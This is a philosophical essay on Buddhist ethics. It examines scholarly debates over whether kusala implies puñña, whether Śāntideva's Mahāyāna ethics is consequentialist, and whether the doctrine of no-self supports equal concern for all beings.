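Keown and Harvey disagree about whether *kusala* acts always produce *puñña*. Keown holds that they do so as reliably as a lamp gives light. Harvey allows exceptions, including acts at the higher stages of the path, which lead out of rebirth. The important case is the arahant, who is said to have gone beyond *puñña*. The Sri Lankan scholar P. D. Premasiri observed that no passage in the Pali canon describes an arahant as discarding both *kusala* and its opposite, *akusala*. In one discourse an arahant reflects that he used to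 have greed, which was *akusala*, and that its absence now is *kusala*. This fits Keown's earlier view that an arahant gives up only the karmic effects of good deeds, not goodness itself.

Keown now explains the six verses that scholars usually cite on this point differently. None of them contains the word "arahant", and he suggests that they describe any monk who has left behind a householder's worries about good and bad luck. This is possible for some of the verses, but in one the person has also "transcended birth and death", which is too much to claim for an ordinary monk, and in another the speaker is addressing the Buddha.

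If Harvey is right, an act can be *kusala* without bringing the agent future happiness, so *kusala* cannot simply mean "ripening in happiness". The later commentators avoided this conclusion with their doctrine of "functional" volitions. Keown traces that doctrine to a mistake in the *Niddesa*, an early commentary whose author treated *kusala* and *puñña* as synonyms.

### The advice to Rāhula

Many scholars, including Goodman, cite the Buddha's advice to Rāhula, then a novice, as evidence that Buddhist ethics is consequentialist. The Buddha asks Rāhula what a mirror is for, and Rāhula answers that it is for looking at oneself. The Buddha tells him to examine his actions of body, speech and mind in the same way.

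Before acting, Rāhula should ask whether the act would afflict anyone and whether it is unwholesome, with painful consequences and a painful "ripening". He should ask again during the act, and stop if he sees that it is having these effects. Afterwards he should look back and, if the act did cause affliction, confess it and resolve not to repeat it.

Harvey points out that the affliction of others cannot be a karmic result, because karma returns to the person who acted. It must be ordinary harm, such as the loss a thief causes his victim. "Ripening", however, is the usual term for karmic results. Rāhula therefore has to consider the harm he may do to others and the pain that may later come to him, but the Buddha never tells him that either one makes the act unwholesome.

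The review afterwards suits a consequentialist best, since Rāhula has to look at what happened and not only at what he meant to do. But he could also learn about his motives from it. A novice who sees how much a remark has hurt someone may realise that he was angrier than he thought.

### Which explains which?

A conversation between King Pasenadi and Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, gives better evidence for the consequentialist answer. Ānanda says that wise people censure unwholesome conduct, and the king asks what makes conduct unwholesome. He questions each reply, and Ānanda describes such conduct first as faulty, then as injurious, then as resulting in pain. Finally Ānanda says that it leads to affliction for oneself, others or both, and that because of it "unwholesome states increase and wholesome states diminish".

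If each reply explains the one before, unwholesome acts are unwholesome at least partly because they hurt. But Ānanda does not define unwholesomeness purely in terms of pain, since his last reply is about character as well as affliction and uses the word "unwholesome" itself. A Chinese version of the conversation lacks the steps about injury and painful ripening, but Ānanda still ends with both harm and the destruction of wisdom.

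In another discourse the Buddha urges his monks to abandon what is *akusala*, and adds that he would not ask this of them if it led to harm and suffering. This suggests that goodness depends on results, but he is explaining when he would give the advice. A teacher who still thought greed was bad might withhold advice to abandon it if the advice would hurt his students.

Other passages support the opposite answer. The Buddha says that any action born of greed, hatred or delusion is unwholesome and blameworthy, and that it ripens in pain. Here the pain seems to follow from the quality of the act. He also speaks of "dark" actions with a dark ripening, and Harvey takes this to mean that the result is dark because the action already was. He teaches that misconduct cannot ripen in something pleasant. If "misconduct" just meant conduct that ripens in pain, this would be true by definition and hardly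 worth teaching.

So future karmic pain is probably not what makes an act unwholesome, but harm to other people still might be. Harvey himself thinks dark actions are dark because they cause affliction here and now. A utilitarian can accept this, since she can explain why killing is wrong without karma.

We can separate harm from motive by looking at cases where they diverge, such as a monastic rule made after a monk shot some crows. Under this rule, a monk who kills a living being he took for a lifeless object commits no offence, but one who tries to kill a lifeless object he took for a living being commits a minor offence. Harvey thinks such gradings also indicate how unwholesome the acts are. A discourse on giving also distinguishes acts by motive. Someone who gives to a monk to enjoy the reward after death goes to the lowest heaven for a while, whereas someone who gives to prepare the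 mind for meditation is reborn among the Brahmā gods.

These cases favour the view that greed, hatred and delusion are what make individual acts unwholesome. They don't quite establish it, because a consequentialist could blame the monk for a dangerous habit, since he may well hit a real crow next time. Neither Harvey nor Abraham Vélez de Cea thinks a single criterion is enough. When someone kills an animal to feed a starving person, for instance, Harvey finds a wholesome volition to feed and an unwholesome volition to kill in the same act.

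Even if acts are unwholesome because of their roots, we can still ask what is wrong with these roots, which are greed, hatred and delusion. The Buddha tells a people called the Kālāmas that anyone overpowered by these states will kill, steal and lie, and that this leads to long-lasting harm and pain. This answer strongly supports a consequentialist reading. But the arahant who reflects on his former greed calls it unwholesome without mentioning its consequences. The disagreement is now about motives rather than acts, which is closer to what Kagan meant by the foundation of a moral theory.

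### The limits of philology

Philology can correct some mistakes, such as the belief that an arahant who has gone beyond *puñña* has gone beyond goodness. It can also show that *kusala* covers meditation and wisdom as well as what English speakers call morality.

But even if everyone translated *kusala* as "wholesome", the dispute about moral theory would remain. The commentators call a *kusala* state of mind healthy because it is free from the sickness of the defilements (greed, hatred and delusion). Keown could welcome this comparison, since health is part of living well, not just a means to it. A utilitarian could welcome it too, and say that we care about health because illness causes suffering.

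The history of the word also doesn't show what the people who used it thought made an act *kusala*. The English word "right" once meant "straight", but that doesn't settle whether Kantians or utilitarians are correct about what makes an act right.

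## Is Mahāyāna ethics a form of consequentialism?

Charles Goodman and Barbra Clayton argue that Mahāyāna ethics in its mature Indian form is consequentialist, or at least largely so. They draw on two books that Śāntideva wrote for people training as bodhisattvas. The *Guide to the Bodhisattva's Way of Life* is a poem, and the *Training Anthology* is a collection of passages from Buddhist scripture with his own comments. In these books Śāntideva comes much closer to stating what makes an act right than the Buddha does in the early discourses, where readers have to infer it from remarks made for other purposes.

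In *Consequentialism, Agent-Neutrality, and Mahāyāna Ethics*, Goodman (2013) finds act-consequentialism in Śāntideva, who judges a bodhisattva's actions by their results. Goodman finds a complex rule consequentialism in the earlier Mahāyāna author Asaṅga, who discusses why the rules of moral discipline exist and when a bodhisattva may break them.

### The passage on downfalls

Near the beginning of the *Training Anthology*, Śāntideva gives a general description of a "downfall", a breach of the bodhisattva vow. A bodhisattva undergoes a downfall if he fails to make a sincere effort to stop all the present and future suffering of all sentient beings and to bring about all their present and future happiness. He must look for the conditions that make this possible and work against whatever prevents it. He must cause small pains to prevent great ones, and give up a small benefit to achieve a greater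 one. If he neglects any of this "even for a moment", he is at fault.

Goodman wrote in *Consequences of Compassion* (2009) that this passage has every distinctive feature of classical act-utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian Buddhist ethics divides classical utilitarianism into five claims, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

| Claim | What Śāntideva writes | Is the claim there? |
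|---|---|---|
| Hedonism: well-being is happiness and freedom from suffering | The bodhisattva works against pain and for pleasure | Yes, and no other good appears |
| Universalism: everyone's well-being counts | The effort is for "all sentient beings" | Yes |
| Maximisation: one should choose the greater good over the lesser | He accepts small pains and gives up small benefits for greater ones | Yes, where the cost is small |
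| Aggregation: one adds up gains and losses across different beings | Nothing about how happiness should be distributed | Only by inference |
| Consequentialism: only outcomes make acts right | Only outcomes appear | Only by inference |

If Goodman is right, Śāntideva stated utilitarianism about a thousand years before Jeremy Bentham. But the case for aggregation depends on Śāntideva's silence about distribution, which is weak evidence. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Śāntideva, Goodman concedes that Śāntideva never explicitly describes someone who must harm one person to save another from a greater harm.

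Most of Śāntideva's trade-offs are between the bodhisattva and somebody else. In the *Guide*, he tells the bodhisattva to give up his life only for someone whose compassion is as pure as his own, because then there is no overall loss. A utilitarian would reason about self-sacrifice the same way. But many people who would accept such a trade in their own lives would refuse to impose it on others. Śāntideva comes closer to imposing such a trade when he allows a bodhisattva to eat meat if it leads to a great benefit, since it is the animal that is harmed.

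Gordon Davis thinks distribution does matter to bodhisattvas. In *Traces of Consequentialism and Non-Consequentialism in Bodhisattva Ethics* (2013), he compares their ideal to Kant's "kingdom of ends", a community whose members contribute equally to a system that protects virtue and happiness. Bodhisattvas now carry far more of the burden than anyone else, but they hope everyone will eventually share it. Davis sees this as a sign that the vows rest partly on a principle of fairness. He doesn't rule out a consequentialist reading of Śāntideva, though. Equality would come about anyway if every being reached the best possible state, even if no one valued it for itself.

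Clayton's position is more mixed than Goodman's. Jeyapalasingham (2025), in *Śāntideva and the Transformation of Mind*, describes it as a hybrid of consequentialism and virtue ethics. Some of Clayton's evidence concerns merit. In early Buddhism an arahant stops producing merit, but Śāntideva expects even advanced bodhisattvas to keep producing it so that they can transfer it to other beings and help them progress. Bodhisattvas also cultivate their good qualities for the sake of others. This makes virtue useful to everyone, but a virtue ethicist would also expect good people to benefit others.

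### Adding virtue to happiness

Śāntideva doesn't mention virtue as a good in the passage on downfalls, which is odd because he organised the *Guide* around the six perfections. In Goodman's character consequentialism, virtue is part of welfare, alongside happiness.

The term "character consequentialism" goes back to Philip Ivanhoe's work on early Confucian ethics. In *Character Consequentialism* (1991), the way to maximise the good is to maximise the number of virtuous people in society, although nobody can become virtuous by aiming directly at the good results of virtue. Ivanhoe's Confucians also value family ties, both for their own sake and as the source of wider social virtues. Goodman's Buddhist version gives the family no special place. He cites scriptures such as the *Inquiry of Ugra*, in which a bodhisattva learns not to favour his own children over other people.

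The simplest way to write the theory as a formula is:

value = happiness + *w* × virtue

Here *w* is the number of units of happiness that one unit of virtue is worth. Suppose an abbot is raising money for famine relief. If he flatters a vain patron (option A), the gift will add 10 units of happiness, but the flattery will reduce the two men's combined virtue by 3 units. If he appeals to the patron's compassion (option B), the gift will be smaller and add only 6 units of happiness, but their combined virtue will rise by 2 units.

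- Option A is worth 10 − 3*w*.
- Option B is worth 6 + 2*w*.

The options are equal when 4 = 5*w*, or *w* = 0.8. Flattery scores higher below that value (8.5 to 7 when *w* is 0.5), and honesty scores higher above it (8 to 7 when *w* is 1). Two people could therefore accept the same theory, agree on all the facts and still give the abbot opposite advice.

No Buddhist author gives a value for *w*. Śāntideva had little reason to look for one, because he believed that virtue and happiness go together. He writes in the *Guide* that people suffer because they want happiness for themselves, and are happy because they want it for others. On this view, the abbot has probably miscalculated, and flattery will bring less happiness in the long run.

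When Śāntideva does weigh goods against each other, they are usually of the same kind. He weighs small pains against great ones, and he tells the bodhisattva to be ready to sacrifice some of his own wholesome qualities to develop those of other bodhisattvas. Neither comparison requires a relative weight for happiness and virtue. A modern Buddhist can choose a value for *w*, but her answers to the hard cases will then come from her own judgement, not the tradition.

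Siderits avoids this problem because, in his aretaic consequentialism, character traits are valuable only for the happiness they produce. He could ask whether people disposed to be honest make the world happier than people disposed to flatter, without needing to score the abbot's two options. If they do, he could advise the abbot to become honest, even if flattery would do more good today.

This explains why Buddhists wrote so much about character, and it lets Siderits treat the precepts as advice about which traits to develop. It fits the passage on downfalls less well, because Śāntideva faults a bodhisattva there for each moment in which he passes up a greater benefit, and so seems to be judging conduct directly. Siderits also has to say that compassion would be worthless if it did not make anyone happier, which Keown and Goodman would both deny.

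### Harris's objections

Harris (2015), in *On the Classification of Śāntideva's Ethics in the Bodhicaryāvatāra*, doubts that anyone can tell which moral theory Śāntideva held. Harris starts from the purpose of the *Guide* (the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*), which is to train bodhisattvas. In one verse Śāntideva asks what use frustration is if there is a remedy, or if there is none. This is sensible advice for someone who is getting angry, but it isn't evidence for a theory of right action.

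Other verses are harder to classify. Śāntideva asks what is so special about him that he should seek happiness only for himself, when others want it just as much. This can be read as an argument for impartiality or as a meditation for becoming less selfish, which may help the meditator even if the reasoning is open to objections. Harris leans towards the second reading, partly because Śāntideva does not answer obvious objections here, whereas he does so at length in his chapter on wisdom.

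Jeyapalasingham also reads Śāntideva's ethics as a training of the mind, citing a verse about leather. Nobody could find enough leather to cover the whole earth, but leather shoes protect the feet just as well. Likewise, Śāntideva says, he cannot control the outside world, so he will control his own mind instead. The verse shows that he thinks a bodhisattva should begin with the mind, but it doesn't count against consequentialism, because the reason for wearing shoes is that they achieve the same result with much less leather.

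Mahāyāna Buddhists also believed in "skilful means", the practice of teaching people whatever will help them at their stage of the path, even if it is false. In the *Lotus Sūtra*, a father gets his children out of a burning house by telling them there are exciting toys outside. Śāntideva gives readers several reasons to become bodhisattvas. He promises merit, warns about the karma of selfishness, appeals to their compassion, and describes the bodhisattva's life as the highest fulfilment. Harris points out that he never singles out any of these as the real reason.

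This is a strong objection to building a theory on single verses of the *Guide*. It is weaker against the passage on downfalls, because Śāntideva introduces that passage as a general test for telling real downfalls from apparent ones, and an inaccurate test would not help people do that. But he wrote the passage for people who had taken the bodhisattva vow. Harris repeats Michael Barnhart's point that a standard for bodhisattvas is not a standard for everyone unless everyone ought to become a bodhisattva.

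Harris then assumes, for the sake of argument, that Śāntideva was doing moral theory. Even then, caring about outcomes doesn't make someone a consequentialist, because they may care about other things too. A mother who takes away her son's video games causes a small pain for a greater benefit, but she need not be a consequentialist. Impartial concern is also compatible with other duties. A father can care equally about all his children and still have to keep a promise to their grandfather that only the grandfather's favourite will inherit his money.

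Goodman would therefore need a passage in which nothing limits the pursuit of good results. Harris asks whether a bodhisattva should badly damage one being's spiritual progress if this would spur countless others towards Buddhahood. He knows of no Buddhist text that rules out a constraint against causing such harm. The passage on downfalls doesn't help Goodman, because the pains that Śāntideva requires the bodhisattva to cause are small.

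Even if Goodman found such a passage, Harris would still say, using Kagan's distinction, that outcomes might not be the foundation of the ethics, even if they are the only factor that makes acts right. A bodhisattva could do whatever is best for everyone because it earns him the most merit, which is an egoist foundation. He could also do it because a person of perfect character would, or because he has vowed to free all beings and must keep his word. He could have several of these reasons at once, or no interest in the question of foundations.

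Goodman argued that Śāntideva's ethics is too demanding to be a virtue ethics like Aristotle's, which leaves people room for their own projects. Harris replies that this depends on what flourishing involves. Someone who thought a good life included running back-to-back marathons would accept a great deal of pain as part of flourishing. Śāntideva writes that bodhisattvas enter hell "like swans into a pool of lotuses" to help the beings there, and that the joy of freeing others is the bodhisattvas' fulfilment.

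Goodman could answer that many utilitarians have recommended impartial benevolence, while Western egoists and Aristotelians usually have not. Finding it in Śāntideva would then make it more likely that he is a consequentialist. Harris thinks this overlooks what Buddhists believe about the world. If karma rewards kindness and most ordinary ambitions lead to suffering, a well-informed egoist will devote himself to other people too.

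Harris is equally sceptical of reading Śāntideva as a virtue ethicist. Śāntideva defines generosity and perseverance, but Harris argues that a utilitarian could do that too. To defend the reading, one would have to show that Śāntideva explained right action in terms of these virtues.

Harris's alternatives are not equally plausible. Helping others only for merit earns less merit, so an egoist foundation would work best for people who did not think about it. The vow has better textual support, since Śāntideva defines a downfall as a breach of it. But he also gives reasons for taking the vow. In the first verse of his own in the *Training Anthology*, he observes that others dislike fear and suffering just as he does. If that is why a bodhisattva should take the vow, then the vow is not the deepest explanation.

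### Does it matter who does the good?

Goodman has a better reply to the egoist and virtue-based foundations. In 2009 he argued that Mahāyāna ethics is probably consequentialist because it is agent-neutral, meaning that it gives everyone the same aims, whereas most of consequentialism's rivals are agent-relative. Harris objected that people can share an aim for agent-relative reasons. For example, each bodhisattva might try to free all beings in order to earn his own merit, perfect his own character or keep his own promise.

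In his encyclopedia article, Goodman discusses another passage from the *Training Anthology*. Śāntideva asks what difference it makes whether the bodhisattva or somebody else promotes the welfare of the world, as long as no benefit to sentient beings is lost. Goodman takes the answer to be "none". In his example, Martha should give up a chance to do a little good if this would allow Vivek to do more.

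An egoist could not easily agree, because merit goes to whoever does the good deed, so it matters a great deal to Martha who does it. Someone whose final aim was her own virtue would have a similar difficulty, especially as Śāntideva asks for the sacrifice of wholesome qualities in the same passage. Harris could reply, as he does about bodhisattvas who transfer their merit, that giving something away is generous and so itself earns merit. He could also treat Śāntideva's question as a way of weakening attachment.

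Goodman adds that both foundations are in tension with Śāntideva's argument that suffering has no owner, although Harris thinks this argument may itself be a skilful means. The vow-based foundation is harder to rule out, because a bodhisattva could have promised to pursue exactly this shared aim.

In the article, Goodman cautiously treats the passage as evidence for consequentialism. He says that even if Śāntideva was not a consequentialist, a fully agent-neutral ethics would have much in common with many consequentialist theories.

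Goodman debated Amod Lele, one of his critics, at Princeton in November 2022. According to *Video debate* (2022), a post on Lele's blog, Goodman defended a utilitarian reading of Śāntideva and Lele a eudaimonist one, in which ethics rests on the agent's own flourishing. In *Honing in on a disagreement* (2023), Lele accepts that Śāntideva's ethics is agent-neutral, meaning that it gives all moral agents the same aim, the well-being of all sentient beings. He thinks Śāntideva was wrong to give them all this aim, so the disagreement is now about ethics rather than interpretation.

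### Cunda's meal

Anyone who reads Buddhist ethics as consequentialist also has to explain why Buddhists care so much about intention. A common test case is the Buddha's last meal. In the Pali account, the *Mahāparinibbāna Sutta*, a smith named Cunda gave him food that made him ill with dysentery, and he died soon afterwards. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the smith Channa, but in the sutta that is the name of a monk.) The Buddha did not want anyone to blame Cunda, and said that Cunda had gained merit from his gift.

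Cunda's case is a problem only for consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results, since they would have to say he did something terrible. Many utilitarians instead judge acts by their expected results, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Cunda had no reason to think the food would do harm, so they can praise him as readily as a virtue ethicist can.

The Buddha's reason for praising the gift is also less clear than the usual retelling suggests. He expected Cunda to feel remorse, so he asked Ānanda to tell Cunda that two gifts of food bring more merit than any others: the meal before a Buddha's awakening and the meal before his final passing. He did not mention Cunda's intention. He meant the message to comfort Cunda, so Harris's warning about reading therapeutic advice as moral theory applies here too.

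A better test would separate intention from expected outcome, as Fink did with the driver who saves five people out of hatred for the sixth. Śāntideva comes close to this question when he permits forbidden acts to "a compassionate person who sees it will be of benefit". If only expected outcomes mattered, seeing the benefit should be enough without compassion. A consequentialist can answer that people without compassion are poor judges of what will benefit others, especially when they already want to break the rule.

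## Does the doctrine of no-self require equal concern for everyone?

Śāntideva's standard for bodhisattvas applies to everyone only if everyone ought to become a bodhisattva. In the eighth chapter of the *Guide* he seems to offer a reason why they should. He argues that suffering has no owner, so nobody has grounds for putting the prevention of their own suffering first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars now call this the Ownerless Suffering Argument. If it works, anyone who accepts the doctrine of no-self should care equally about all beings, whether or not they have taken the bodhisattva vow.

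### The argument

The argument comes at the end of a longer passage, verses 90 to 103, which Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014) translate and discuss in *The Śāntideva Passage*. Śāntideva observes that other people dislike suffering as much as he does. An imagined opponent answers that their suffering does not hurt him. Śāntideva replies that the suffering of his future body does not hurt him now either, yet he guards against it. He also asks why the hand protects the foot if each person should look after only his own pain.

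The comparison with the hand is weak. As Priest and colleagues point out, a hand and a foot belong to one functioning body, whereas different people seem to have separate interests. But in verse 101 Śāntideva turns to the nature of persons. A series or a collection is unreal, he writes, in the way that an army is unreal. An army is nothing besides its soldiers, and a person is nothing besides a stream of events. We can set out the reasoning in five steps:

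1. A person is a series of mental and physical events, and a series is not a real thing in addition to its members.
2. So suffering ultimately has no owner.
3. Suffering is bad, and its badness is a reason to prevent it.
4. If suffering has no owner, nobody has a stronger reason to prevent some of it because it is his own.
5. So everyone has the same reason to prevent all suffering, wherever it occurs.

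Śāntideva may not have written the verses on ownerless suffering. The oldest surviving version of the poem is much shorter, and these verses appear to be later additions. In the early version, a bodhisattva learns to identify with other people, as if the whole world were one body. The reviser seems to reject identification with any self. Paul Harrison thinks Śāntideva revised the poem himself, but Priest and colleagues find the additions too clumsy to be his and doubt that the two ideas fit together. Indian and Tibetan commentators nevertheless read the longer version as a unity, and the modern debate is about that version.

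### Persons as useful fictions

The first two steps express a view that Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, calls Buddhist reductionism. Scholars of the Abhidharma held that the world ultimately consists of momentary events called *dharmas*, such as a patch of colour or a twinge of pain. On this view, chariots and persons are "conceptual fictions", which exist only because people find it convenient to group many events under one name. Prajñākaramati, an Indian commentator on the *Guide*, gives the example of a line of ants, which looks like a single thread but consists only of one ant after another.

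It can still be true, by convention, that the same person was once a child and is now old. In *Reply to Paul Williams* (2000), Siderits explains this with an example from *Milinda's Questions*, a Pali dialogue between a king and a monk. A lamp burns all night. The flame at dawn is not the evening flame, but each flame produced the next, so people rightly say that one light shone all night. In ultimate truth, the child and the old man are neither the same person nor two different persons, because at that level there are no persons.

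Derek Parfit defended a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he cited Buddhist texts. Harris (2018) explains in *Altruism in the charnel ground* that Parfit thought a person's identity over time consists mainly in psychological links, such as memories, beliefs and desires, and in overlapping chains of such links. He imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. One day the machine fails to destroy the original, and two people now have the traveller's memories. Parfit held that the question of which one is the traveller has no answer, even for someone who knows all the facts. He compared it to asking whether a club that closes and later reopens with many of the same members is the very same club.

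Parfit's reductionism is only about persons, while the Buddhists applied theirs to everything that has parts. He was also more cautious than Śāntideva about what follows for ethics. He thought a reductionist could defend either the Extreme Claim, that we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures, or the Moderate Claim, that psychological links give us such a reason. Even the Moderate Claim would change most people's attitudes, because the links weaken with time, so a woman of thirty would have less reason to care about herself at seventy than at thirty-one. But Śāntideva needs the Extreme Claim, and his fourth step amounts to asserting it.

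Siderits defends the fourth step by arguing that people group events into persons because doing so reduces suffering. Small children are indifferent when a parent warns that they will be sorry tomorrow, and have to learn to think of tomorrow's pain as theirs. Once they do, they take better care of themselves. In a later book, which Harris quotes, Siderits gives the example of flossing. He says the real reason a person has to floss is that pain is bad and she is better placed than anyone else to prevent this pain, though she thinks she flosses because the future pain will be hers.

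On this account, the concept of a "person" works like a rule of thumb whose only purpose is to reduce suffering, so someone should set it aside whenever she could prevent more suffering by helping someone else. She would still take ordinary care of herself, such as by flossing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people on the early and middle stages of the path may spend more time on their own needs than on others', simply because they know more about their own needs and can do more to meet them.

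Paul Williams, a British scholar of Buddhism, objected that Buddhists blame suffering on the belief that one is a person, and don't recommend that belief as a cure. Siderits replies convincingly that the harm comes from believing in something over and above the events, and that a person can use the convention without holding that belief.

### Can there be pain without anyone in pain?

Williams made his main attack on the argument in *Altruism and Reality* (1998), claiming that Śāntideva had "destroyed the bodhisattva path". In the central passage, which Harris (2011) quotes in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, Williams argues that if he and a man called Archibald are different persons in any sense, even a conventional one, then "I can still be selfish." So Śāntideva has to deny that persons exist even by convention. But a bodhisattva who cannot tell one person from another cannot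 tell who is in pain, and so cannot help anybody.

This objection fails because Śāntideva never claimed that selfishness is impossible. Harris, following Barbra Clayton, compares Śāntideva's reasoning to an argument against discrimination. An employer can tell men from women, but needs a relevant difference between them to justify paying them differently. Śāntideva can likewise admit that he and Archibald are conventionally two people, and ask why that should matter.

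Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, answered Williams differently, by rejecting his assumption that a conventional person must be a separate individual. Wetlesen thought that a bodhisattva could come to regard other people as part of himself. This fits Śāntideva's comparison with the hand and the foot, but not the verses in which suffering belongs to no one.

Williams also argued that pain without a subject makes no sense, because pain is a state that someone is in or a change that someone undergoes. Siderits agrees that, conventionally, every pain is somebody's. He denies only that the subject is ultimately real. Describing pain as somebody's does not show that the subject is ultimately real, just as saying "it is raining" does not show that something does the raining.

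Defining pain by its function, which is to make an organism protect itself, might show that pains need subjects, but it would also make pain depend on facts about nerves and evolution. Pain would then be as conventional as the organism, whereas Williams wants to say that hurting is what pain is in itself. In his reply, Siderits concedes that the argument for altruism fails if pains ultimately must have subjects. Neither proves his case, which is worse for Śāntideva, because he needs the second step to be true and Williams only has to make it doubtful.

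Śāntideva's argument faces a further difficulty because he belonged to the Madhyamaka school, whose members held that nothing is ultimately real, including pain. If pain and persons both exist only by convention, he cannot dismiss persons as fictions and still take pain seriously. Priest and colleagues note that if we could disregard whatever exists only conventionally, we could disregard suffering too.

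Siderits suggests that the argument is a provisional teaching, since Śāntideva establishes emptiness only in the next chapter. This may also help with Williams's worry that people would find a bodhisattva aloof if he cared about their pain and not about them. Once a bodhisattva realises that pains are no more real than persons, he can pay attention to individuals again. But the argument relied on pains being more real than persons, which he no longer believes. Siderits doubts that reductionism can survive the Madhyamaka critique, but he suspects that some of its ethical consequences can. Equal concern would have to be one of them for the argument to keep its force.

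### Why not care about nobody?

When an opponent asks why we should prevent suffering, Śāntideva answers that nobody denies that we should. He adds that we should prevent either all suffering or none. Harris asks what is wrong with preventing none.

Most people think that suffering is worth preventing and that they may put themselves first to some extent. Śāntideva uses no-self to discredit the second belief but keeps the first. Harris objects that both beliefs may depend on thinking of suffering as happening to lasting persons. When he imagines a world in which suffering occurs only as isolated flashes, unconnected to any other mental event, he has no intuitions about whether anyone ought to prevent it.

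If Śāntideva restores the importance of persons to explain why suffering matters, his own future becomes important to him again, because it belongs to the same conventional person. If he insists that persons are fictions, he may lose the reason to care about anyone. Harris calls this "Śāntideva's dilemma".

The dilemma is real, but denying the self weakens one of the two beliefs more than the other. The belief that I may put myself first is about me, so it would naturally weaken if there were less to me than I thought. The belief that agony is bad isn't about anyone in particular. People who see a mouse in a trap think its pain is bad without wondering whether it is the same mouse from one minute to the next. Harris himself allows that a moment of deep depression, or of root canal treatment without anaesthetic, may be bad in itself. His remaining objection is that a state can be bad without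 anyone being obliged to prevent it. That is a fair point, but it applies to nearly every moral theory, not just those that deny the self.

John Pettit tried to fill the gap with a psychological argument that selfishness comes from an instinctive sense of "I", so a person who gets rid of that sense will no longer be selfish. Harris replies that losing this sense removes an obstacle to helping others but doesn't give a reason to help them. Someone with no attachment to herself might be calm and do nothing to help.

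### One's own future

Even without an enduring self, people are connected to their own futures in a way they are not connected to strangers. If someone drinks too much tonight, that person, not a stranger, will have the hangover tomorrow. Priest and colleagues think that this causal continuity makes prudence reasonable, and that Śāntideva's comparison between other people and his future self therefore fails.

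Prajñākaramati anticipates the objection that a person is at least a single series, and so has reason to protect its later parts. He answers that the series is not a single real thing either. But the opponent can accept this, since the objection relies on the causal links between the parts, not on any extra thing they compose. Siderits gives a better reply, which is that the links explain why I am well placed to prevent my own hangover but give no reason to think it is worse than anyone else's.

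Siderits assumes that people think of themselves as lasting persons only in order to reduce suffering. Harris doubts this, drawing on Susan Wolf's criticism of Parfit. Wolf pointed out that persons can develop skills, make works of art and form deep relationships, all of which take time. Someone who cared only about the next ten seconds could do none of these things. And if people cared about others only while they remained psychologically similar, parents would have little concern for the adults their small children will become. So there are practical reasons for treating a whole life as a unit that do not depend on an enduring self.

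Harris finds an answer to Wolf earlier in Śāntideva's chapter, in verses set in a charnel ground, where people left corpses to decay. Śāntideva imagines vultures uncovering the veiled face that a lover once longed to see, and he calls a village a charnel ground full of moving corpses. Harris thinks these verses supply a missing premise, that ordinary ambitions and attachments never bring lasting satisfaction. If so, the rich life that Wolf describes is an illusion, and it gives nobody a reason to put his own future first.

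This makes the chapter coherent but the argument much less widely acceptable, because Śāntideva now needs his readers to believe that friendship and art are worth very little. Many people who doubt that the self exists will not believe that.

Harris also raises a problem for anyone who thinks no-self is the crucial premise. Even if people had enduring selves, and my future self were identical to me in the deepest possible sense, other people would still hate suffering as much as I do. Śāntideva could still ask what is so special about me, and "it will really be me" would not be an obviously better answer than "it will be me by convention".

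Gyaltsab Darma Rinchen, a fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator, read much of the passage this way. As Priest and colleagues reconstruct his argument, suffering is bad in itself, all beings want to avoid it, and anyone who gives priority to his own must explain what is special about him. They object that this begs the question, because someone who grants that all suffering is bad has already granted the conclusion. That is nearly right, but an egoist can accept that all suffering is bad and still think he has an extra reason to prevent his own. Gyaltsab challenges him to say what that reason is, and the doctrine of no-self rules out one answer.

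### Proof or meditation?

In 2011 Harris concluded that every version of the argument he had examined failed, and suggested reading the verses on ownerless suffering as a meditation instead. A meditator who feels attached to herself can reflect that there is no self. When this makes her apathetic, she can turn her attention back to people and their suffering. The two thoughts do not have to fit into a single proof, because she uses them at different times.

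Śāntideva recommends something like this elsewhere. In the ninth chapter, he allows the bodhisattva to keep a delusion about sentient beings in order to relieve suffering, but advises meditating on the absence of self when that delusion feeds attachment. Similarly, in his chapter on patience, he tells an angry person that her enemy is like an apparition, but insists that getting rid of the anger is still worthwhile because it ends suffering.

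But this reading presupposes that the meditator has already decided to become a bodhisattva, so the verses would give nobody else a reason to become one.

The passage can be read as both a proof and a meditation. The reviser moved part of it from the chapter on effort to the chapter on meditation and added references to meditating. But Priest and colleagues note that Buddhists also meditate by going over arguments, and Prajñākaramati checked these verses for the standard faults of a logical proof. Lele holds in *The Metaphysical Basis of Śāntideva's Ethics* that Śāntideva used claims about reality as premises for ethical conclusions. By 2018 Harris had accepted that Śāntideva might be trying to convince his readers as well as train them.

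### From no-self to a moral theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian Buddhist ethics says it is hard to see how the argument could support anything except a consequentialism that covers all beings. Goodman argues from no-self to consequentialism by treating momentary experiences as what matters morally, so the aim is to bring about good *dharmas*.

Sridharan's *Selfless Ethics* (2016) disputes this, arguing that particularism fits Buddhist metaphysics better. Goodman's *Consequentialism, Particularism, and the Emptiness of Persons* (2016) replies that Śāntideva tried to turn Buddhist teachings into a general framework and repeatedly justified departures from moral rules. This is a good reason to doubt that Śāntideva was a particularist, but it does not show that his framework follows from no-self.

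In a short rejoinder, *Utility Monsters and the Distribution of Dharmas* (2016), Sridharan grants that Goodman's theory is coherent and in many ways compelling, but argues that the passages Goodman cites do not support it, because promoting good *dharmas* is not the same as promoting the well-being of individuals. If only good moments count, a bodhisattva could do as much good by bringing new, blissful beings into existence as by rescuing those already in the hells, whereas Śāntideva's bodhisattvas go to the hells to rescue the beings there.

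Sridharan's criticism of Goodman is more convincing than the case for particularism. Anyone who accepts the ownerless-suffering argument accepts the general principle that "this suffering is mine" is never, by itself, a reason to prevent it first.

But the principle does not require anyone to add up suffering and minimise the total. Suppose a nurse can relieve either one patient's agony or the mild headaches of many others. If she adds up the pain, enough headaches will outweigh the agony. She might instead hold that the most intense pain always comes first, however many people have milder pain. She could follow either policy without knowing whose pain it is, and either is compatible with accepting all five steps of Śāntideva's argument.

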